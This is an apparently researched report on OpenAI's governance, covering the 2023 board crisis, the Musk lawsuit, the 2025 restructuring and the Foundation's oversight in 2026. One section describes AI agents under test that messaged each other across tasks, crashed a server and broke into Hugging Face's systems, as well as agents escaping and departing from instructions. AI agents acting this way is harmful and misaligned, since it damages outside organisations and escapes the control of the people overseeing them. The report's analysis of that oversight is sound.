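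Soon after Altman's return, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat, which let it attend board meetings and see confidential papers. Microsoft had reportedly learned of the dismissal only just before the public did, and having an observer made another surprise much less likely. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining its relationship with OpenAI. It said that it was confident in the new board's progress. Giving up the seat reduced Microsoft's access to information but didn't change its licence or its position as OpenAI's supplier.

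### The outside review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported to a committee of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but did not release the full report, as O'Brien and Hadero noted at the time.

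According to the summary, the old board acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale ruled out safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as reasons for the decision, which left only the loss of trust. It also found that the directors had rushed, without warning any of the people most affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

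The summary's main gap, as 9to5Mac (2024) pointed out, is that it gives no reason for the loss of trust. WilmerHale concluded that the statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the old board's decision and rationales, which means that the directors gave their real reasons, but the summary leaves open whether Altman had in fact misled them, as they alleged. The full report might settle this. Without it, outsiders have to accept the judgement of a committee whose members owed their seats to the settlement.

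On the day it published the summary, OpenAI put Altman back on the board and added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, and created a board committee on mission and strategy. The hotline could make the board less dependent on executives for information, which had been a problem for the old board. None of the changes reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft or what employees stood to lose in a dispute.

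Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she worried about the new directors because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). In late 2024, OpenAI dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and she left.

### What witnesses said under oath

Sworn accounts of the dismissal became public only in late 2025 and 2026, through Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He lost in May 2026 after OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman misled his board.

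Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She added that they were increasingly unsure whether the charity's board was exercising meaningful oversight of the business, when the stakes for safety were about to get much higher.

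Her testimony helps to reconcile WilmerHale's findings with the press reports that safety was among the motives. The directors may have acted partly out of concern for safety even if they had no complaint about any particular product. They worked part-time and learned about the company's models mainly from its executives, so if they could not rely on the chief executive, they could not tell whether a model was safe. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, gave an earlier example. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

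Murati gave the most specific evidence about safety. She said Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Musk's side also paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify as an expert on charities. Asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

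Altman denied the accusations. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he blamed the conflict on "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

Four witnesses testified that Altman had lied to or misled people, but their accounts are not fully independent. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her account of the safety review with the lawyer concerned, and later admitted that he had not known first-hand whether the model had gone through review. He did have direct knowledge of one episode, in which he said Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

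The witnesses Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies, which might benefit if OpenAI lost customers or staff. But Sutskever also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, so he stood to lose heavily if he damaged the company. Because he repeated the accusation despite this risk, it is more credible that he believed it, though not that he was right about every episode.

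### Was the board right, wrong or powerless?

One view is that the directors were right to dismiss Altman but handled it badly. The testimony supports both parts of this view. The directors had serious complaints from two of the company's most senior people, and the power to act on them. But they had not secured the support of Murati, their choice as successor, and had not prepared an explanation for employees or investors. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced", and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

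Those who hold this view need to explain how the directors could have prepared. To win over staff and Microsoft in advance, the directors would have had to tell them the plan, which Sutskever kept secret because he was sure that Altman would stop it if he heard. They could at least have given examples to support the decision once it was public. Nadella said that he never got a clear reason from them and called the affair "amateur city". The directors may have been protecting Murati, whose material filled the memo, or following legal advice, but their silence let Altman's supporters supply their own explanation. McCauley testified that she had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup".

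The opposite view is that the board acted badly and the staff and Microsoft were right to reverse its decision. WilmerHale's criticisms of the process fit this view, as does the weakness of the memo, since Sutskever suggested people the board might interview but did not speak to them himself. Murati thought Altman was deceptive and still wanted him to stay, so a reasonable person could know of the complaints and consider dismissal a mistake. On this view, the mission needed a working company, which the directors put at risk without good cause.

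But the reversal had the same fault as the dismissal, because the board decided first and investigated afterwards. It rehired Altman on 21 November and did not retain WilmerHale until 8 December. The threat of mass resignation would have worked just as well if every accusation had been true. So even if the outcome was correct, that alone should not reassure people about the next dispute, when the directors might have a better case.

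The third view is that no board could have resisted the pressure to reinstate Altman. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* leans this way, attributing his return to Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force". Toner and McCauley argued similarly in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves under the pressure of profit. They had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation other than their own mistakes.

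The details of the five days weaken this view. Murati's support for Altman mattered a great deal, and given what she had told Sutskever, she might not have offered it. The dismissal also did not have to come just before a large share sale. If the board had named a successor loyal to its decision, published two or three solid examples and waited until the employees had sold their shares, it might have lost some researchers and kept the rest. Even in defeat, the old board got Altman to return without his seat and stay off the board until the review was over.

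The directors could also have held out and let the company fail, an option Toner reportedly defended. The Charter gave her some support, since it says OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. But in November 2023 most of the staff would probably have gone to Microsoft, an ordinary company with shareholders, no charity above it and no Charter. Microsoft was also the investor that OpenAI's 2019 structure was supposed to keep from taking control, so refusing to give in would no longer have served the purpose for which the board held its power.

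## OpenAI's restructuring and the two attorneys general

After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI's charity still legally controlled the business. By September 2024 Altman was reportedly planning to end that control and take shares in the company himself, according to Transformer.

In February 2022, before the boardroom crisis, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit from formal control to "mitigate private benefit risk". The judge in Musk's lawsuit cited the plan in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. "Private benefit risk" presumably refers to American tax law, under which a charity can lose its tax exemption if it serves private interests, such as those of investors. If so, OpenAI had a legal as well as a commercial reason to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

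### The case for changing

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Press reports said the money would turn into debt if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment, so keeping the old structure risked leaving OpenAI with a large debt while it was spending far more than it earned.

In December 2024, OpenAI publicly argued for the restructuring. It said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares, without the cap on returns that had applied since 2019. It also said that a successful business would leave the charity better funded.

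This explains why investors wanted the cap removed, but not why the charity had to stop choosing the directors. A company can sell ordinary shares and let someone other than the investors elect most of its board, as Anthropic was already doing. OpenAI ended up with a similar arrangement ten months later.

### The first plan and its reversal

Under the December plan, OpenAI's business would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" its own operations. The charity would hire a separate staff and fund projects in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign against the conversion, points out that this would have left the charity with only the powers of a minority shareholder. The charity could not have dismissed the chief executive or withheld a model from release. The attorneys general would also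 have lost their authority over the business, because their authority over a charity extends to a company only to the extent that the charity controls it.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could obstruct the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She opened a review on 9 October 2024, when the plan had only been reported in the news, and hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets there. Either could have sued, and because investors had set a deadline, even an unsuccessful lawsuit might have done OpenAI serious harm.

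On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that it had changed its plan and that the charity would keep control of the new company. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent after that announcement, said that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions".

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also cited its talks with them, along with the views of civic leaders, so the claim does not rest on the officials' word alone. Musk's lawsuit may have helped. In March, according to Fortune (2025), federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to halt the conversion but strongly indicated that she would be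 inclined to block it if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. It is unclear how much each of these pressures mattered, but OpenAI replaced its published plan after just over four months because people outside the company objected. None of DeepMind's ethics boards or review panels is known to have changed a decision of that size.

The new plan did not satisfy the critics. In a follow-up letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain argued that the charity would stop managing the business and merely be its controlling shareholder. The charity could choose directors, but they would be free to weigh the mission against profit unless the company's certificate of incorporation required otherwise. Jennings and Bonta negotiated for another five months and obtained a change to the certificate that covers part of what the critics wanted.

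### What OpenAI agreed to

The final terms are in two documents. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, is a signed agreement with OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's Attorney General issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, based on a similar list of commitments.

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, in the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. As long as it holds them, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or weaken the Class N rights. It usually needs the same approval to create other shares that can vote on directors.

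The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can the shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders need a two-thirds vote to do so, and those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors about 47%. If votes followed those holdings and the Foundation objected, the others would have needed Microsoft's support and roughly nine-tenths of all the shares outside the Foundation. The Foundation would still have picked the replacements. The vote is therefore a poor way to take control of the board, though the possibility of removal may make directors more careful not to annoy investors.

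Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance its mission against other interests, including stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI's certificate makes an exception for "safety and security issues", on which directors must consider only the mission. If they delayed a dangerous model at great expense, a stockholder would have little basis for complaining that they had ignored the share price.

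The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the Foundation's board, can require safety measures and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general preserved this existing power, which the committee "has and will continue to have" under the California agreement. The agreement also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters. OpenAI must send Bonta the contract but need not publish it. The committee's detailed powers come from an unpublished board resolution of September 2024, and the Foundation can change them if it gives Bonta advance notice.

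**Directors who serve only the nonprofit.** The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors. At least one more Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year. The rest could sit on both boards, and at the start everyone except Kolter did. These directors must take yearly training on their duty to put the mission before private interests. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

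OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission, which is more than Delaware's statute requires. But the agreement does not specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could comply with a fairly uninformative one.

The two states describe OpenAI's commitment to its Charter differently. In Delaware's version, the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In California's, it "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use. A duty to publish a document is much weaker than a duty to obey it. Not For Private Gain also notes that the Charter's stop-and-assist clause is not in the company's certificate, where it would be legally binding. A lawyer in Jennings's office nevertheless called the Charter one of the key concessions. If OpenAI ignored the clause, an attorney general could argue that it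 had broken its word, but might not win.

Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Foundation must give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in the Class N rights or a headquarters outside California. He can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but he cannot veto it and would have to persuade a court to stop it. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company managers every quarter.

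The table compares this outcome with the structure it replaced and with OpenAI's first proposal.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The charity's board ran the business | The company's own board, with the charity as a minority shareholder | The Foundation appoints and can remove directors; the SSC can halt a release |
| Directors' duty | Mission ahead of profit in every decision | At most, a balance between mission and profit | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance on everything else |
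| Ownership of AGI | Reserved for the charity to govern and outside Microsoft's licence | No special right for the charity | The company's, with Microsoft's access to models running through 2032 |
| Enforcement | Attorneys general, through the charity | Shareholders only | Attorneys general, through the Foundation and the agreements |

The charity's biggest loss was its board's power to keep AGI off the market and withhold it from Microsoft. The Foundation now has only its general powers over directors and safety, and Microsoft will have access to any AGI that OpenAI builds before the licence ends. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss" but accepts that the board's old power would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

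### The missing word

OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its annual tax return to the Internal Revenue Service. Ebrahim's comparison showed that the filing for 2024 no longer included the word "safely" or the line about financial return. The remaining statement says that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI generally answers the charge that it has abandoned its purpose by saying that its mission has not changed. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers argued this at the 2026 trial. The wording gives them some support, because the shorter sentence closely follows the opening of the 2018 Charter. The directors' duties also come from the charity's certificate of incorporation, not from a tax return, and the California agreement ties the company's mission to that certificate. The Delaware Department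 of Justice describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

Deleting the phrase about financial return arguably made the filing more accurate, since by 2024 the charity controlled a business that had promised investors billions. OpenAI has no such excuse for deleting "safely", since it still claims to believe in safety. Removing that word probably changed no legal duty, but it took away a public standard for judging the company.

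### Musk v. Altman

The attorneys general negotiated over OpenAI's restructuring, and Musk separately asked a court to enforce the company's past promises. He first sued in February 2024, withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court in August. His central claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

A charitable trust can arise when somebody gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. A gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create one. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he said he did so on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. OpenAI said the donations came with no such conditions.

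In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to block the conversion while the case went on, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. She offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake.

Musk also had to show that he was entitled to sue. California can let a private person bring a case on the state's behalf, but Bonta refused to let Musk and Zilis do so in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers let Musk sue anyway, as a donor. She relied partly on an earlier California case in which a donor who had funded a professorship at UCLA sued because the university failed to appoint anyone qualified. OpenAI objected that Musk had given most of the money through donor-advised funds, which legally owned it before passing it on. The judge replied that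 accepting this argument would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce. If other courts follow her, donors who attach conditions to their gifts can sue an AI charity even when the attorney general chooses not to.

The evidence about the founding promises was mixed. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the structure, and Brockman sent assurances. That November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard of OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018, he wondered in an email whether its big donors knew.

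But Musk had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". In August 2018 Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm, and Musk did not respond. He later argued that these disclosures were inadequate because they did not show that OpenAI would move nearly all its intellectual property and staff out of the charity, or that investors could collect more than $250 billion before the charity received the surplus.

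The judge sent the dispute to trial. By then Musk was pursuing two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026), and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted OpenAI's for-profit arm to return more than $130 billion to the charity. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes the argument that the arm had "generated value for the non-profit".

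On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, and Musk could not sue over harm that occurred before them. The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had broken a trust, because the verdict form's instructions were to skip that question if they found the claim late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

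Musk promised to appeal. Because his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, he needs either a final judgment on the whole case or permission to appeal this part early. He asked for that permission on 19 May. According to the latest account, from Mondaq, the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The court has appointed a mediator, so the two sides may settle first. An appeal would be difficult because higher courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and DW reports that the judge suggested as much.

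In Musk's case, Gonzalez Rogers accepted that founding promises can bind a company if a donor made them a condition of a gift, but nobody has decided whether OpenAI's donors did so. The time limits for suing also favor a company that changes gradually, because donors who sue at the first suspicious sign may have little evidence, while those who wait until the change is obvious may miss the deadline. Musk's private messages and OpenAI's internal notes became public only because his case reached discovery, when each side must hand over documents.

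### How much public control survived

*Not For Private Gain* (2026) calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though it says the nonprofit kept its critical responsibility for safety. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. It argued that OpenAI had plainly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever the charity's formal powers, and urged the attorneys general to reject the deal.

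If Public Citizen is right about 2023, though, the charity gave up less in 2025 than the legal documents suggest. The old board had sweeping authority, but it nearly lost the company when it used that authority to dismiss Altman. A committee can more easily use the power to hold back one model, because employees are much less likely to resign en masse over a delay and the committee does not have to prove that the chief executive is a liar before it acts. The attorneys general used to have a general power to investigate the charity, and they have now gained a contract, regular meetings and advance warning of big changes. Not For Private Gain concedes that this could mean more oversight in practice.

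The weakness is that the protected area may be narrow. Neither agreement fully defines "safety and security". A decision to lobby against a law, sell to an army or concentrate a valuable technology in a few hands could harm the public without counting as a matter of safety or security. Directors could then weigh that harm against profit, as they would at any other public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of such a decision.

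The overlap between the boards is another problem. Apart from Kolter, every member of the SSC in October 2025 was also a director of the company whose models the committee reviews. The law requires them to disregard the company's interests when they sit on the committee, but they would still have approved its business plans and heard its managers' arguments for a quick release. They may well manage to disregard those interests, but it would be difficult, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they had.

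Jennings and Bonta preserved an important part of the charity's control, which OpenAI would probably have abolished without them. But comparing the result with the December plan makes it look better than it is, because that plan was OpenAI's opening offer. Compared with the 2019 structure, the Foundation lost its authority over ordinary business decisions and its special claim on AGI. It could also give up its remaining control, because the California agreement lets its own board decide to surrender the Class N shares, and nearly all of that board's members are also directors of the company. If they decided to do so, the attorney general then in office would have 21 days' notice in which to go to court.

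## OpenAI's first year under the restructuring agreements

Under the restructuring agreements, the OpenAI Foundation's strongest powers are over safety, and two groups of critics have checked how it used them in the first year. Not For Private Gain (2026), which had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, reviewed 20 commitments in early September 2026. It rated five as kept, three as possibly broken, and four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. It presumed that OpenAI had kept the other eight, largely because nothing public suggested otherwise. These include regular meetings with the attorneys general and training for directors who sit on both boards, neither of which leaves any public trace.

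The *OpenAI Report Card*, from around the first anniversary in late October, is harsher and less careful. For example, it says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, but its source for the number is a post on a careers website. In May, its authors had complained about OpenAI's board to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Both scorecards are advocacy, although many of their facts come from court testimony and OpenAI's own statements.

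### The models that the committee delayed

The best evidence that the Foundation's powers are real comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). On 12 May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

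Kolter gave this account under oath, but it helped his own side, since OpenAI was the defendant. If it is accurate, the committee delayed the release of some models.

But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. The committee has had the power to delay releases since September 2024, so both formal requests could predate the restructuring agreements. Kolter's description would fit either a two-day wait for missing test results or a two-month wait while a competitor took the lead. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee or that its requests disrupted their plans very little.

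### Directors of both boards

OpenAI had a year to add a second director who, like Kolter, served only the Foundation. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, but neither met this requirement because both joined the company's board as well as the Foundation's. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the SSC. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

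Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests, and advised the US government on AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

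The *OpenAI Report Card* says the appointment looks like a public relations move because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. The uproar may well explain the timing, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to say that its industry was heading for disaster. The more serious limit is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still help to run the company the Foundation is supposed to control.

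Many of them also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six such directors among the ten in office before Christiano arrived:

- Sam Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer.
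- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince run Nubank and BNY, two financial companies that buy OpenAI's services.

About two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to look into the deal. The *Report Card* also says that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that a U.S. House committee has opened an investigation.

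The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the company's board decide which outside interests count against independence. If the only test is whether a director works for OpenAI, every director except Altman passes. A director with ties to a customer may still care about safety, since a bank, for example, has good reason to want secure software. A stake in a computing supplier is more troubling, because the director gains when OpenAI spends more on computing, and OpenAI can afford that only if it keeps selling new models. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell what such a director must do when the board discusses the supplier.

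### The committee's staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors, so they need other people to read test results, question engineers and follow up on problems. The agreements require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out this support. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time helping the Foundation oversee the company.

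The Foundation started almost from nothing. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had hired its first full-time staff only a few months earlier. Its announced staff work on grants and general operations. In September 2026 it still had no chief executive, although Altman had said in August that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI.

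When a lawyer at the trial asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". It makes sense not to build a second research laboratory inside the Foundation, but his description left out the Foundation's duty to check the company's work, which was the main thing the attorneys general had preserved.

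The company may be privately lending staff to the committee, as the agreements allow. This would save the members a lot of work, but the employees would be reporting on their own colleagues and managers. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had a similar problem, because they learned about OpenAI's models mainly from its executives. Kolter, a computer scientist, and Christiano are better equipped than most directors to notice gaps in what the company tells them, but they still have to know which questions to ask.

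### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for about two months. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's technical report and the press:

- **May:** A team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
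- **27 June:** Staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face began within days.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had taken about a week to realise this, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

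Published accounts do not name the person who decided to continue in June or to resume in July, and it is unclear whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, so the committee's only confirmed role began after the attack. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, repeats a September TechCrunch report that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety.

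Under the agreements, the SSC oversees safety in both the development and release of models, so it could have demanded an end to the evaluations if it had known about the danger. But the work Kolter described in court was mostly review before a release, and the break-in happened during testing. A final review cannot prevent an accident during testing, so the committee depends on staff to report problems early. If staff did report the warnings, the committee either accepted the risk or asked for changes that did not work.

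Not For Private Gain says OpenAI may have broken the rule that directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The evidence shows that employees badly underestimated a danger, but not that any director weighed profit against safety. The directors may never have faced the question, in which case a rule about how they decide could not have helped.

Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. OpenAI said it looked forward to giving him information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. By then OpenAI had also disclosed that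 its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two federal agencies.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of having "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that he is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation.

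OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI is right that it was not alone, since Anthropic's and Meta's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain acknowledges this but considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

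The complaint's first page lists claims under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business. Neither is a claim that OpenAI broke the restructuring agreement. But Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, and the complaint refers to the two together as "OpenAI", so the state is holding the Foundation, a charity, responsible for failures it was supposed to help prevent.

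### Two sets of safety rules

OpenAI's main rules on dangerous models are in its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. A group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation to management, and the chief executive, or someone he chooses, decides whether to release the model. The SSC can overrule that decision. The framework predates the restructuring, so it does not describe the SSC as a committee of the Foundation or mention the powers that the attorneys general secured for it.

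The framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI left out the safeguards for Critical models because it planned to write them before any model got that far. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in August and promised to update the framework. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI had still not updated it when it announced that Astra was Critical, and argues that the company was improvising its safeguards for the model. OpenAI began releasing Astra the same week as the announcement.

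Another watchdog, the Midas Project, says OpenAI has not followed its own rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments for Astra, including one on loss of control. In February the group had made a similar complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said lacked safeguards the framework required.

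OpenAI rejected the February complaint but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. This may be a fair reading, but OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided what it meant, and it set out its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, when the stricter reading would have hindered the release.

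In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the European Union's AI Act and with SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law. The table shows the main differences that Not For Private Gain identifies.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops further development until it has set suitable safeguards | No such commitment |
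| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging thresholds and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group's job | Not assigned to the group |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Penalty under SB 53 for breaking it | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

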